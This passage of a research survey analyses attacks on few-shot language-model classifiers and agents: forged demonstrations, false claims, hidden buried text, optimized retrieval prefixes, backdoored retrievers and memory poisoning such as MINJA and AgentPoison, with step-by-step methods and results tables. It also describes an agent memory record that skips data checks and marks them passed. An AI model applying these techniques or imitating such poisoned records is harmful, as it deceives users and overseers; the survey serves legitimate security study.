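The main classifier was Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, and each of its prompts contained 32 randomly chosen examples. He and colleagues also tried the attacks on DeepSeek V3.1, a much larger model from August 2025. It is unclear whether DeepSeek's prompts contained examples, because the heading of one results table refers to 32-example classifiers, but according to the text DeepSeek performed best with none.

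He and colleagues chose the settings for each attack, such as the number of added sentences, by trying many combinations on the Llama classifier. An attacker who can't query the target couldn't do this, so the best Llama results are somewhat optimistic. DeepSeek is a fairer test because the settings weren't chosen on it.

### Moving the blank to another text

The template attack forges a demonstration. In the coffee machine prompt, it would look like this, with the source of each part on the left:

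```
ASSEMBLY   Classify the sentiment of each review as positive or negative.

POOL       (three genuine examples with their labels)

ASSEMBLY   Review:
QUERY         [the customer's real review, which is negative]
QUERY         [a forged label line: negative]
QUERY         [the forged start of another review: a positive text]
ASSEMBLY   Sentiment:
```

The customer's real review now looks like a fourth completed example. The program's final "Sentiment:" comes after the positive text, so the model labels that text "positive". The program then records this answer for the whole submission.

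The forged label is correct, and so is the model's answer, but the answer is about the wrong text. Poisoning an example with a false label works differently, by teaching the model a false rule. Adding genuine examples may therefore not dilute this attack as the mathematical models predict, because those models treat a bad example as evidence that competes with the good ones, and this forged example agrees with them. Extra genuine examples might even strengthen the pattern that the attacker copies. In the Llama tests, one forged example was enough despite the 32 genuine ones.

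The attacker doesn't always need to know the prompt's exact layout. On toxic comments, the attack removed all of Llama's original recall with each of eight combinations of forged prefixes and label names. On illicit promotions, it removed between 17.9% and 100%, depending on the combination. He and colleagues describe the attack as insensitive to these choices, but that is true only for toxic comments.

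A practical weakness of the attack is that anyone who reads the submission will find a stray label and an unrelated text at the end. He et al. argue that people concentrate on the beginning, where the real message is, but this is more plausible for a long web page than for a short product review.

### False claims and buried text

The false-claim attack, one of the two that don't forge demonstrations, adds a statement that the text is harmless or positive. These statements worked better at the end of the text than at the beginning. At the end, moderately confident claims worked better than very emphatic ones, perhaps because emphasis looks suspicious. A single claim at the end lowered recall on illicit promotions by 61.1 points, and using more than eight added little.

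The third attack places the harmful text among harmless texts, usually 16. If a website displays formatted text, the attacker can use formatting tags to hide the harmless texts from human readers while leaving them in the model's input. Hiding them did not make the attack less effective.

### Results

The attack success rate in this table is the drop in recall on the harmful class, so it cannot exceed the recall before the attack.

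| Task and model | Original recall | False claim | Template | Buried text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, Llama 3.1 | 95.3% | 95.3% | 95.3% | 95.3% |
| Sentiment, DeepSeek V3.1 | 97.9% | 19.6% | 87.9% | 97.9% |
| Toxic comments, Llama 3.1 | 88.4% | 69.2% | 88.4% | 83.2% |
| Toxic comments, DeepSeek V3.1 | 84.0% | 8.0% | 82.2% | 40.8% |
| Illicit promotions, Llama 3.1 | 95.7% | 78.9% | 95.7% | 47.9% |
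| Illicit promotions, DeepSeek V3.1 | 74.8% | 60.2% | 74.8% | 14.5% |

(In their tests of defences, He and colleagues give different rates for the false claim on Llama: 62.2% for toxic comments and 95.5% for illicit promotions. They may have used different settings.)

The highest success rate in the paper's summary is 95.3%, although the template attack reached 95.7% on illicit promotions. On sentiment, a rate of 95.3% means Llama no longer recognised any negative reviews. All three attacks reached this maximum, so the sentiment results can't be used to tell which is strongest.

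The template attack and the false claim differ more clearly on DeepSeek. The template attack still removed between 89.7% and 100% of the original recall, depending on the task. The false claim became much weaker on sentiment and toxic comments, although He and colleagues describe its performance on the two models as "generally consistent".

The template attack adds both harmless text and a forged structure, and either could mislead the model. On toxic comments and illicit promotions, one harmless text after a forged label did more damage than 16 harmless texts without a forged label, so the structure seems to matter. A more direct test would add the same single text with and without the forged label.

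Hiding a negative review among 16 positive ones made both models label the submission positive every time, but that is a reasonable label for a submission that is mostly positive. The toxic-comment results are clearer evidence of failure, because one abusive passage is enough to make a comment toxic.

### How older attacks fared

He and colleagues also tested four older attacks, which replace words with synonyms, misspell them or insert invisible characters. These attacks normally use the target's answers to find the most damaging edits. Because the rules barred querying the target, the researchers used the answers of a substitute instead. This was BERT, a smaller language model that they had trained on each task. The substitute was 91% to 95% accurate.

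The edits rarely worked on the few-shot Llama classifier. The best older attack lowered recall by about 8 points on toxic comments, 10 on illicit promotions and 12 on sentiment. Small edits can do much more damage to few-shot classifiers when attacks such as advICL edit the examples with feedback from the model. The older attacks also had less freedom in this comparison, because they made at most 16 small changes while the new ones could add whole passages.

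### Forged examples and injected commands

A forged example doesn't need to make the model follow the attacker's instructions instead of the developer's, as an injected command does. The model continues its assigned task but labels the wrong text.

*SoK* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) similarly distinguishes injections that mislead the model through the instruction itself from those that mislead it through the text's apparent source. A forged example fits the second category because the attacker's text appears to come from the developer.

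The difference matters for a filter that looks for commands:

| Added text | What the model has to do | Would the filter find it? |
|---|---|---|
| Injected command | Follow the attacker's order | Yes, if it recognises the wording |
| False claim | Believe a statement about the text | Only if the claim is phrased as an order |
| Forged example | Continue the pattern and label the last text | No, because there is no order |
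| Buried text | Judge the submission by its overall content | No, because there is no order |

A filter could look for label lines instead, but an attacker can change the prefixes. A strict filter might also reject legitimate messages that contain questions and answers.

Attackers can combine the two methods, as Mastenbrook did. In *Goal Hijacking Attack on Large Language Models via Pseudo-Conversation Injection* (2024), attacks that forged turns of a conversation succeeded more often than a plain command to ignore the previous text, which worked 78.7% of the time on GPT-4o and 69.3% on Qwen 2.5. Newer models resist plain commands much better, so forged structure may now be a bigger part of the problem.

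### Do chat roles help?

Early users of language models typed labels such as "User:" and "Assistant:" to show who was speaking. Developers later replaced these labels with special markers inserted by software (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026, *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*). The markers assign each part of the prompt a role, such as system, user or tool. A developer can therefore put the genuine examples and the query in separate messages. A forged example would then sit inside the query's message, which should make it easier to recognise.

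An attacker may be able to forge the markers too. Chang, Jun and Lee (2025), in *ChatInject*, hid instructions in the data that AI agents received from their tools. Some attacks used a single command, and others used a forged seven-turn conversation that made the command seem justified. An attack succeeded if the agent carried out the whole malicious task. The averages below were calculated from the paper's individual results and cover six open models and two sets of tests.

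| Attack | Plain text | With role markers |
|---|---|---|
| Single command | 10.2% | 39.0% |
| Forged conversation | 13.8% | 45.6% |

The forged conversation helped the attack a little, but the markers helped far more. An application can delete exact copies of its markers from incoming text, but Chang and colleagues found that altered versions also worked.

Even genuine markers may not determine which role a model assigns to text. Ye and colleagues trained small classifiers to identify that role from the model's internal activity. When they put user-style text inside tool markers, the classifiers still gave it an average probability of 76% to 88% of being user text in four open models. In a separate test on agents, a plain injected command succeeded at most 2% of the time on all but one model. Adding forged reasoning in the model's own style raised the success rate to between 56% and 70%.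 Like false examples, forged reasoning works by imitating a trusted part of the prompt.

Gros and Gleave (2026) tested role separation on newer models in *Evaluating using Mock Tool Calls to Quarantine Untrusted Prompt Inputs*. In one task, a model graded answers to school mathematics problems, and the attacker tried to make it accept a text with no solution. With everything in one user message, attacks on GPT-5.4 succeeded 28% of the time on average. Moving the grading instructions to the system role raised the rate to 43%, and also presenting the answer as a tool result raised it to 60%. Adding a warning to the system message cut the rate to 2% when the answer stayed in the user message, but the rate was 63% when the answer was presented as a tool result.

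Across all of Gros and Gleave's tasks and models, the tool layout was clearly worse in 29 of 60 comparisons and clearly better in one. They suggest that models learn in training to treat tool results as facts. The successful texts mostly repeated the desired verdict and claimed that someone had already checked the answer, much like the false-claim attack. Gros and Gleave's attacker, unlike the one in *ICL-Evader*, could improve each text over seven rounds of feedback.

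Some developers also train models to give system messages priority over user messages, and user messages priority over tool results. This training teaches a model which instruction to follow when two conflict, but the template attack contains no instruction, so there may be no conflict to resolve. Training could still help if it taught the model to treat the whole query as one piece of data, whatever its layout. Neither Chang and colleagues nor Gros and Gleave tested forged labelled examples. Their results show that role separation is unreliable, but not how well it would work against the template attack.

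## Experiments on the step that selects the examples

A false example forged inside the query always reaches the model. One planted in the example pool may not, because the program might never pick it. A planted example has to meet two conditions: the program must select it for the prompt, and it must then change the model's answer. The chance of success is the product of the two probabilities:

```
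P(success) = P(selected) × P(answer changes, given selection)
```

Most tests of advICL, ICLAttack and BadChain measure only the second probability, since the researchers put the altered examples straight into the prompt. The two probabilities can differ widely. In *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (USENIX Security 2026), Chang, Bao and colleagues hid instructions in an email that an AI assistant could retrieve. All three versions of the email ranked among the top five results for every question, but GPT-4o gave the attacker's answer only 14%, 2% and 16% of the time.

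### How the selection rule changes the odds

Suppose the coffee machine shop has a pool of 10,000 labelled reviews, five of them planted, and each prompt contains eight examples. If the program draws the examples at random, about 0.4% of prompts (8 × 5/10,000) will contain a planted review. Almost all of those prompts will have one planted review and seven clean ones.

With nearest-neighbour selection, by contrast, an attacker who can guess what a query will say can write five reviews that resemble it more closely than any clean review does. These reviews then fill five of the eight places in the prompt. In the simplified regression model, controlling about half of the examples is enough to change a label.

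The number of examples per prompt, k, has opposite effects under the two rules:

| Examples per prompt | Random draw: chance of at least one planted review | Nearest neighbours: places that five planted reviews can fill |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.2% | 4 of 4 |
| 8 | 0.4% | 5 of 8 |
| 32 | 1.6% | 5 of 32 |

Near-copies crowd out other examples in practice. Yu and colleagues added altered copies of training examples to a pool while building their defence, DARD. The retriever then filled most of the places in the prompt with versions of the same example, until the researchers allowed only one version of each example per prompt.

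The attacker's advantage applies only to queries similar to the planted text. Five reviews about a leaking water tank would probably never appear in a prompt about a noisy grinder. The attacker might need 5,000 planted reviews to dominate the prompts for 1,000 unrelated queries.

### Random and retrieved examples under attack

Yu and colleagues made the most detailed comparison of selection rules. They ran Llama-2-7B with eight examples per prompt on six datasets: three of reviews (SST-2, MR and CR), two that test whether one text follows from another (RTE and MNLI), and one of question types (TREC). They chose the examples at random, with kNN-ICL, or with one of three retrievers. The retrievers were BM25, which counts shared words, and SBERT and Instructor, which compare embeddings.

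The experiments tested seven attacks. Three misspell or replace words in the query. Another three alter the examples. Of these, advICL edits the wording, and the other two swap labels, starting with the label that most influences the answer. One of the label attacks can change any label, while the other must keep the number of examples per label the same. The seventh attack replaces half of the example pool with irrelevant news text.

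The attack success rate here is the relative loss of accuracy. These are averages over the six datasets, with the three query attacks combined:

| Selection | Clean accuracy | Query attacks | advICL | Label swaps | Label swaps, same counts | Irrelevant text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 79.9% | 59.0% | 24.1% | 88.8% | 59.8% | 4.0% |
| kNN-ICL | 80.0% | 56.6% | 77.2% | 65.2% | 61.4% | 6.1% |
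| BM25 | 81.4% | 54.9% | 27.7% | 90.6% | 53.0% | 4.8% |
| SBERT | 83.2% | 54.9% | 31.5% | 91.2% | 54.6% | 6.4% |
| Instructor | 82.6% | 54.1% | 31.3% | 88.9% | 56.4% | 5.2% |

Retrieving the examples made attacks on the query less effective. Yu and colleagues report that the attacks' success rate was 4.87 percentage points lower with Instructor, the best of the three retrievers, than with random selection. They suggest that similar examples give the model extra evidence about the task, so it depends less on the exact words of the query.

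For attacks on the examples, they report in their summary that retrieval raised the success rate by 2%, but in the main text they give a range of 1% to 6%. The evidence for this is weaker, since the average change over all three attacks on the examples ranged from a 0.5-point fall with BM25 to a 1.5-point rise with SBERT. Retrieval clearly strengthened advICL, but it weakened the label swaps that kept the counts the same.

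A retrieved example may do more harm when someone alters it, because the regression formula gives more weight to a false label on a close neighbour than to one on a distant example.

These experiments provide little evidence about the first condition. In the attacks on wording and labels, the attacker knew the query and its correct answer, and altered the examples after the program had selected them. Only the irrelevant text entered the pool before selection. A poisoner who has to act in advance would get worse results than these.

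### Differences between datasets

The effect of retrieval varied widely by attack and dataset, which the averages don't show. On SST-2, retrieval lowered advICL's success rate from 33.6% with random examples to between 25.6% and 28.2%, but raised that of unrestricted label swaps from 92.3% to more than 99.5% with all three retrievers. On RTE, retrieval raised advICL's success rate from 14.3% to 18.8% with BM25, 27.5% with SBERT and 28.1% with Instructor.

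The protection against query attacks varied too. With Instructor, the attacks' success rate fell by 10.5 points on CR, a set of product reviews, but did not fall on MR, a set of film reviews. With SBERT, it rose by almost 3 points on RTE. A developer therefore can't assume that retrieval will make a particular application safer, even against attacks on the query.

The most unusual result was on TREC, where label swaps that kept the number of examples per label the same succeeded 40.6% of the time with random examples, but only 3.4% to 10.0% of the time with retrieved ones. A question's nearest neighbours probably tend to be questions of the same type. If all eight examples have the same label, swapping labels among them changes nothing.

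The advICL attack had a high success rate against kNN-ICL. Yu and colleagues think this is because small edits to the examples shift the model's output probabilities, so the program finds different neighbours and counts different votes. Unrestricted label swaps were less effective against kNN-ICL than against the other methods, perhaps because the stored labels still contributed to the vote.

### Irrelevant examples and other models

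Filling half of the pool with unrelated news text reduced accuracy by only 4% to 6% on average. With random or retrieved examples, the loss was largest on RTE (10% to 16%) and was less than 2% on MR. This agrees with the other evidence that content chosen to mislead does far more damage than useless content.

The loss was slightly larger with retrieval than with random selection, even though a retriever should be good at avoiding irrelevant text. One possible reason is that replacing half of the pool also removes many of the close neighbours that make retrieval useful.

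Yu and colleagues repeated the tests on RTE with four other models of 7 or 13 billion parameters, and most of the attacks still worked. Irrelevant text had almost no effect on Vicuna-7B, a version of Llama 2 trained further to follow instructions.

They also tested whether attacks prepared on one model worked on another. Most succeeded 15% to 40% of the time on models of similar size. advICL did not transfer, probably because its edits exploit small details of one model's behaviour, whereas a swapped label has a similar meaning for every model. Label swaps were less effective against models trained to follow instructions.

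Larger models were generally somewhat more resistant. The average attack success rate was 6% lower for the version of Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters than for the one with 13 billion. But Mixtral, a larger relative of Mistral-7B that uses only part of its network for each token, was at least as vulnerable as Mistral-7B. All these models date from 2023 or early 2024.

### How an attacker writes text for a retriever

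An attacker can make text rank highly with a word-overlap retriever such as BM25 by reusing the words expected in the query. Text can rank highly with an embedding retriever even if it makes no sense to a person.

Chang, Bao and colleagues divide the planted text into two parts, one for each condition. The first is a short prefix that makes the retriever select the text. The second is the instruction or false claim that the attacker wants the model to act on. Their program searches for a prefix as follows:

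1. It generates 5,000 random prefixes, normally ten tokens long.
2. It joins each prefix to the second part, obtains an embedding of the result and measures its cosine similarity to the query's embedding.
3. It keeps the best fifth and makes the tokens in them more likely to appear at the same positions in the next round.
4. It repeats this 30 times and returns the best prefix it has found.

The attacker needs to know the query and be able to request embeddings from the same model, but doesn't need the model's weights or the other documents. A full search takes up to 150,000 requests. With OpenAI's small embedding model, it cost $0.21 per query.

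The researchers tested this on 11 public document collections of tens of thousands to 8.8 million documents each. For each of 100 queries per collection, they planted one text and checked whether it ranked in the top five results. It never did without a prefix, but with a prefix of five to ten tokens it almost always did on seven of the collections. MS MARCO, a collection of web passages, and ArguAna, a collection of arguments, were harder, but prefixes of about 15 tokens typically succeeded more than 80% of the time.

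The study's summary reports nearly 100% retrieval "across 11 benchmarks and 8 embedding models". But the main results for the 11 benchmarks used only one embedding model, and the comparison of the eight models used only one collection of financial questions. In that comparison, the planted text reached the top five every time with seven models and 90% of the time with OpenAI's.

The size of the collection made no clear difference. What mattered was how closely the clean documents matched the query:

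```
selected if: similarity(query, planted text) > similarity(query, fifth-best clean document)
```

On MS MARCO, the fifth-best clean document had an average similarity of 0.75 when the attack succeeded and as much as 0.82 when it failed. On a medical collection where the attack always succeeded, the average was about 0.64. Adding five very relevant documents might therefore protect a query, but adding unrelated ones would not, even if there were 100,000 of them.

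The prefix also has to suit the retriever. Prefixes prepared on OpenAI's model worked 74% of the time on average across the eight models, including OpenAI's own. Those prepared on any of the other seven models reached the top five on OpenAI's model at most 30% of the time. An attacker who doesn't know which model the victim's retriever uses can therefore get text into the prompt less reliably.

### Queries the attacker has not seen

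Knowing the query makes a large difference to an attacker. *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* (Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues, 2026) studies an attacker who has full access to the retriever's weights but only sample queries, not the actual query. The attack groups similar sample queries and writes one 50-token document for each group, using gradients to choose the tokens.

They planted 10 or 50 such documents among millions and tested them with new queries. The attack success rate is the share of new queries for which at least one planted document appears in the top 20. With 50 planted documents, the results for five of the eight retrievers were:

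| Retriever | Natural Questions | MS MARCO | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 94.8% | 89.3% | 99.5% |
| BGE-M3 | 21.2% | 6.1% | 55.0% |
| Linq | 14.8% | 0.7% | 43.8% |
| Qwen3 | 5.2% | 0.3% | 11.0% |
| GTE | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Contriever and BGE-M3 are built on an older type of encoder, while Linq, Qwen3 and GTE are built on large language models. Contriever's weakness comes largely from measuring similarity with the dot product, which depends on an embedding's length as well as its direction. A document with a very long embedding can therefore score highly for many queries. Cosine similarity removes the effect of length.

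Larger versions of Qwen3 were mostly harder to attack. On HotpotQA, the success rate fell from 25.1% with 0.6 billion parameters to 11.0% with 8 billion. GTE's perfect result remains unexplained, because its developers haven't published the details of its training. (Chang, Bao and colleagues tested a much smaller model with the same family name, and it usually retrieved their planted text.)

Both studies used the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3. It always placed Chang, Bao and colleagues' text in the top five, but it placed one of Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues' documents in the top 20 for at most 11.0% of new queries. The studies used different search methods and collections, but the main reason for the gap is probably the attacker's knowledge of the query. A text written for a group of queries matches each one less closely, so a clean document about one exact topic can rank above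 it.

Documents prepared on one retriever worked on another less than 1% of the time, for every pair of retrievers in the study. An attacker could do better by first training a copy of the victim's retriever, but the researchers did not test this.

### What carries over to demonstrations

Both studies planted documents rather than worked examples. Their findings about selection should largely carry over, because KATE and similar methods also choose the items whose embeddings are closest to the query's. Three differences are important, and they don't all favour the attacker or all favour the defender.

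A program that retrieves demonstrations usually compares the query only with the input of each example, so the label doesn't affect the ranking. A hostile contractor can therefore copy an expected review almost word for word and attach a false label, without searching for wording that ranks well or adding a meaningless prefix. A hostile customer controls only the wording, so they have to fit the misleading content into the same text that determines the ranking.

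Poisoned examples may also face stronger competition from clean ones than poisoned passages do in document retrieval. A document collection might contain only a few passages that answer a question, but a pool as large as SST-2's contains many sentences that resemble any new one. To outrank them, the attacker needs a good idea of the query's wording, which is hard to predict because few customers closely repeat an earlier review.

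The second condition is probably harder to meet because a poisoned demonstration has to compete with the clean ones. When a single document states a false fact or gives an order, by contrast, nothing else in the prompt may contradict it.

The closest test of a poisoned example pool comes from programming. In *Exploring the Security Threats of Knowledge Base Poisoning in Retrieval-Augmented Code Generation*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025) built a pool of about 12,000 functions without known security flaws, added flawed functions, and had a retriever choose examples for four language models. The attacker did not optimise the planted code, but it could still match a request about as well as the clean code because the data included a flawed and a repaired version of each function.

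When the attacker knew the request and planted a single example, CodeLlama wrote insecure code about 48% of the time. When the attacker didn't know the requests, the researchers selected flawed functions that represented common programming tasks. After they added roughly 2,400 of these, equal to 20% of the pool, about 36% of CodeLlama's output was insecure. Language models write some insecure code even without poisoning, so the attack's effect is smaller than either figure.

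*CodePoisonRAG* (2026) uses a much smaller share, 85 planted functions in a pool of 12,053. As a control, the researchers add the clean versions of the same 85 functions instead, so any difference between the two tests comes from the security flaws and not from the additional relevant code.

### Attacks on the selector itself

An attacker who controls the selector can guarantee the first condition. The malicious tool that Ge and colleagues describe picks the nearest neighbours of the user's code, as an ordinary tool would, and only then renames the variables in those examples. The altered examples therefore still look relevant to the user's request.

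A less noticeable method is to plant a backdoor in the encoder. *Backdoor Attacks on Dense Retrieval via Public and Unintentional Triggers* (2024) describes a retriever that works normally on ordinary queries but returns the attacker's passages when the query contains a trigger.

*Exploring the Security Threats of Retriever Backdoors in Retrieval-Augmented Code Generation* (2025) applies the idea to code examples. The attacker supplies a backdoored retriever and plants ten flawed pieces of code, less than 0.05% of the pool. In tests with 1 to 100 planted pieces, the attack was more successful with more pieces, but even one had a substantial effect. The percentage of poisoned items in a pool is therefore a poor guide to risk when the attacker has also tampered with the retriever.

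Apart from studies of agent memory, very few attacks from 2025 and 2026 seem to target the selection of demonstrations directly, and the clearest cases involve code. Estimating the risk for an ordinary classifier such as the shop's requires combining studies of document retrieval with studies that put poisoned examples straight into the prompt.

### Settings that change the attacker's cost

**Number of examples.** With nearest-neighbour selection, raising k, the number of examples selected, forces the attacker to plant more items to keep the same share of the prompt. *DisarmRAG* (2025), a study of poisoned documents, found that the attack's success rate generally fell as the program retrieved more documents, but stayed above 70% on GPT-4o mini even when k was twice the number of planted items and half of the retrieved documents were clean.

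Retrieving more examples (a larger k) doesn't help if the additional examples are also bad. In Lin and colleagues' tests with known requests, going from one example to three produced 6.5% more security flaws with one of the retrievers. Yu and colleagues tested an attacker who could swap labels as long as the label counts stayed the same. With SBERT, going from two examples to 16 lowered accuracy under attack from 59.2% to 12.5% on SST-2 but raised it from 41.0% to 84.2% on TREC, so the effect of k also depends on the task.

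Some selectors pick diverse examples by avoiding ones that resemble each other. One common rule, maximal marginal relevance, picks examples one at a time. Its simplest form scores each candidate by its similarity to the query minus its similarity to the closest example already chosen.

Suppose the first review selected is a planted one. A near-copy of it has a similarity of 0.95 to the query and 0.98 to the first review, so its score is −0.03. A clean review with similarities of 0.80 and 0.60 scores 0.20 and is selected instead. The attacker could respond by writing more varied reviews. A second planted review with similarities of 0.90 and 0.65 would score 0.25 and be selected over the clean one.

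This gets harder with each additional review, because texts that are all close to the query must be fairly close to each other. If five reviews each have a cosine similarity of 0.90 to the query, at least two of them must have a similarity of at least 0.76 to each other. The later of those two would score at most 0.14, lower than a clean review like the one above. A diversity rule therefore limits how much of the prompt a small group of planted reviews can fill, but it doesn't keep out the first one.

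*Fool Your (Vision and) Language Model With Embarrassingly Simple Permutations* (2023) found that rearranging the examples could lower accuracy even if nobody altered their content, although rearranging the options in multiple-choice questions lowered it more.

In *PEARL*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025) tested Llama-3-8B on two text-generation tasks with two to six examples. They tried every possible order of the examples for each query and counted an attack as successful if the worst order scored at least 50% below the average over all orders. The attack succeeded for more than 50% of queries on one task and more than 80% on the other. A small network trained to propose bad orders did almost as well as the full search.

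These rates are close to an upper limit. Six examples have 720 possible orders, and the worst of 720 answers can be poor partly by chance. The full search also requires knowing the correct answer and controlling the whole prompt. An attacker who can only plant text has much less influence, although a program that arranges examples by similarity would let them affect where their own examples appear.

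**Label balance.** A selector can also take the same number of examples from each class. If the shop's program picked the four nearest positive reviews and the four nearest negative ones, planted reviews with the false label "positive" could fill only four of the eight places.

Yu and colleagues' results suggest that such a limit would help. When the attacker had to keep the label counts the same, the average success of label swaps with retrieved examples fell from about 90% to about 55%. However, the experiment restricted the attacker rather than testing a balanced selector, and the attacker could still mislabel examples in both classes. A contractor who can write reviews as well as label them could do the same by planting favorable reviews marked "negative" alongside unfavorable ones marked "positive".

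## Experiments on agents that reuse past records as examples

An ordinary example pool changes only when someone adds to it, but an AI agent that learns from its own history adds to its pool as it works, because each finished task can become a demonstration for a later one. Anyone who can give the agent a task, or alter a document it handles during one, may therefore be able to add an example of their own to the pool.

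### How a finished task becomes an example

Suppose the coffee machine shop also runs an agent that answers questions about orders. Its prompt might look like this:

```
PAST TASK   When will order 5518 arrive?
ACTIONS     Look up order 5518. Read the delivery date. Send it to the customer.

PAST TASK   Where is my parcel? The order number is 4903.
ACTIONS     Look up order 4903. Read the tracking status. Send it to the customer.

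NEW TASK    When will order 6207 arrive?
ACTIONS
```

This is a few-shot prompt whose demonstrations come from the agent's memory. In *MemoryGraft*, Srivastava and He (2025) describe the process behind such prompts as a cycle:

```
retrieve:  (q1, R1), …, (qk, Rk)     the records in M most similar to q
imitate:   R = model(records, q)
store:     M ← M ∪ {(q, R)}          if the task counts as a success
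```

Here M is the memory, q is the new task and R is the reasoning or actions that the model produces for it. The last step lets a bad example multiply. If the agent imitates a poisoned record and saves the result, the memory then holds two bad records, and the second has the wording of a genuine request.

Agents imitate their records even when nobody is attacking them. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025) calls this the "experience-following property" and lists the spread of errors from one record to the next among the main risks it creates. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, describe a similar problem in agents that save general rules. A faulty rule affects how the agent does the next task, and the agent then derives the same fault from the result.

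### A trigger that retrieves its own examples

In *AgentPoison*, Chen, Xiang and colleagues (2024) assume that the attacker can add a few records directly to the memory, for example because an outside company hosts it. Each planted record pairs an ordinary task containing a trigger with a harmful action, such as a sudden stop by a self-driving car. The attacker searches for a trigger that meets four aims:

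- Queries with the trigger have embeddings far from those of genuine records.
- These embeddings lie close together, whatever else the queries contain.
- The model chooses the harmful action when it receives the planted records.
- The query still reads naturally, according to a small language model.

The search replaces one token at a time, using the encoder's gradients to find promising replacements. The first two aims concern which records the agent retrieves. A query with the trigger maps to an otherwise empty region of the embedding space, where the planted records are its nearest neighbours. Other queries map to other regions and retrieve genuine records.

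Chen and colleagues tested the attack on three agents, using GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 models and two kinds of retriever. The ranges below cover the four combinations for each agent:

| Agent | Memory | Planted records | Retrieved only poisoned records | Attacker's final outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-Driver (driving) | 23,000 past situations | 20 | 78.0–84.4% | 54.7–59.6% |
| ReAct (factual yes-or-no questions) | 10,000 passages | 4 | 58.4–66.7% | 58.6–72.5% |
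| EHRAgent (hospital records) | 700 past tasks | 2 | 96.7–100% | 53.7–68.9% |

On average, the agents retrieved only poisoned records for 81.2% of the queries with the trigger, and the attacker got the intended final outcome, such as a collision, for 62.6%. The paper's summary gives an average attack success rate above 80%, which matches the retrieval figure, not the figure for final outcomes. It also gives the poisoned share of the memory as less than 0.1%, but two records out of 700 are almost 0.3%.

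Even the 62.6% probably includes some ordinary mistakes. For comparison, the researchers tried a trigger from BadChain, the attack that plants a false reasoning step. In one test of this trigger on the yes-or-no questions, the retrieved records were all poisoned 1.2% of the time and the agent never took the harmful action, but the final outcome still counted as a successful attack 45.1% of the time. Without any attack, the agent answered only 51.0% of these questions correctly. The BadChain trigger reached the final outcome 41.6% of the time on average across all 12 tests, so the benefit of the optimised trigger is closer to 20 percentage points than to 60.

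Accuracy on queries without the trigger fell by less than 1 point on average, so ordinary use would not reveal the attack. Like BadChain, the attack works only if somebody puts the trigger in the query.

### Writing to the memory by asking questions

Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction*, removed the need for write access to the agent's memory. Their attack, MINJA, uses only queries that any user could send, and its only trigger is a term that the victim would use anyway.

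In the main example, a medical agent looks up patient records, and the attacker wants it to fetch patient B's data whenever somebody asks about patient A. An ordinary question about A gives the agent no reason to do this, so the poisoned record needs a bridging step, a line of reasoning that connects patient A to patient B. In this case, the bridging step falsely claims that the hospital now keeps A's data under B's number, and everything after it in the record follows logically from that claim.

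The attacker can't write the bridging step into the memory, but can get the agent to write it:

1. The attacker asks an ordinary question about patient A and attaches an indication prompt, a note that makes the false claim.
2. The agent repeats the claim in its reasoning, looks up patient B and saves the question together with the reasoning.
3. The attacker asks again with a shorter note. The agent retrieves the earlier record as a demonstration and copies its reasoning, so it needs less prompting.
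4. After four or five rounds of shortening, the attacker asks the question with no note at all. The agent still copies the false claim.

The last record contains an ordinary question and false reasoning. It is the most useful to the attacker because the retriever compares questions, and this question closely resembles what a real user would ask. The attacker has used the agent's few-shot learning to create the record, and relies on few-shot learning again to mislead the victim.

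Dong and colleagues tested MINJA on three agents. For each row below, they used nine pairs of terms, such as two patients, two drugs or two products.

| Agent and data | Model | Attack queries that produced the false reasoning | Later queries that produced it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EHRAgent, MIMIC-III hospital records (patients) | GPT-4 | 95.6% | 57.0% |
| EHRAgent, eICU hospital records (drugs) | GPT-4 | 98.5% | 90.0% |
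| RAP, online shop (products) | GPT-4 | 96.3% | 77.4% |
| RAP, online shop (products) | GPT-4o | 99.3% | 98.9% |
| Question-answering agent, MMLU exam questions | GPT-4 | 100% | 68.9% |
| Question-answering agent, MMLU exam questions | GPT-4o | 100% | 68.9% |

On average, the attack succeeded in getting records stored 98.2% of the time and in changing later reasoning 76.8% of the time. Dong and colleagues illustrate the danger with the patient case, which has the lowest success rate in the table.

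The last column counts all answers that contain the false reasoning, even those no one would act on. In the exam questions, for instance, the attacker made the agent move its answer four letters along the alphabet, which turns B into F. A user would notice this at once because F isn't among the four options. A wrong prescription or a different product in the shopping basket would be harder to notice.

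Checking whether a task succeeded gives little protection against this attack. EHRAgent and the question-answering agent saved every record. The shopping agent saved only tasks that the user judged successful, but in this attack the user is the attacker and can approve a poisoned record.

### Do users share one memory?

MINJA works only if the victim's agent retrieves records that the attacker's queries created. Dong and colleagues assume that all users share one memory and argue that this is common, because an agent needs many records to be useful. They also cite ChatGPT's setting "Improve the model for everyone" as an example of shared memories, but that setting lets OpenAI train on conversations and does not place one user's saved memories in another user's prompts. For agents that keep a separate memory for each user, they suggest hijacking the victim's account, but an attacker who can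 do that has simpler ways to cause harm.

Memory shared between users is more plausible in the workplace. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *MemPoison*, point to assistants in team chat programs. One example is Anthropic's Claude Tag, which serves everyone in a Slack channel and builds up context shared across the channel. Any member, or anyone who takes over a member's account, could then influence the answers colleagues receive. The shop's order agent would be similarly exposed if it learned from all its customers together.

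Other researchers have criticised the assumptions of these attacks. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) calls it impractical to assume that an attacker can access the memory or the agent itself, since access to the agent would require the user's credentials. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) objects that the MINJA experiments largely used "idealized or controlled settings".

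An attacker does not need a shared memory if they can hide the poison in something the victim's own agent processes, such as a web page or an email. *MemoryDojo* (November 2026), a benchmark, tests this attack. The attacker alters a tool's output in one session and takes no further action, but the agent may save the poison and retrieve it in later sessions.

Srivastava and He also use this route. In their attack, the victim's agent opens a documentation file and runs a block of code in it, which creates a memory of 110 records. Ten of these records present unsafe shortcuts as approved past successes. One describes skipping the checks on a data file and marking them as passed.

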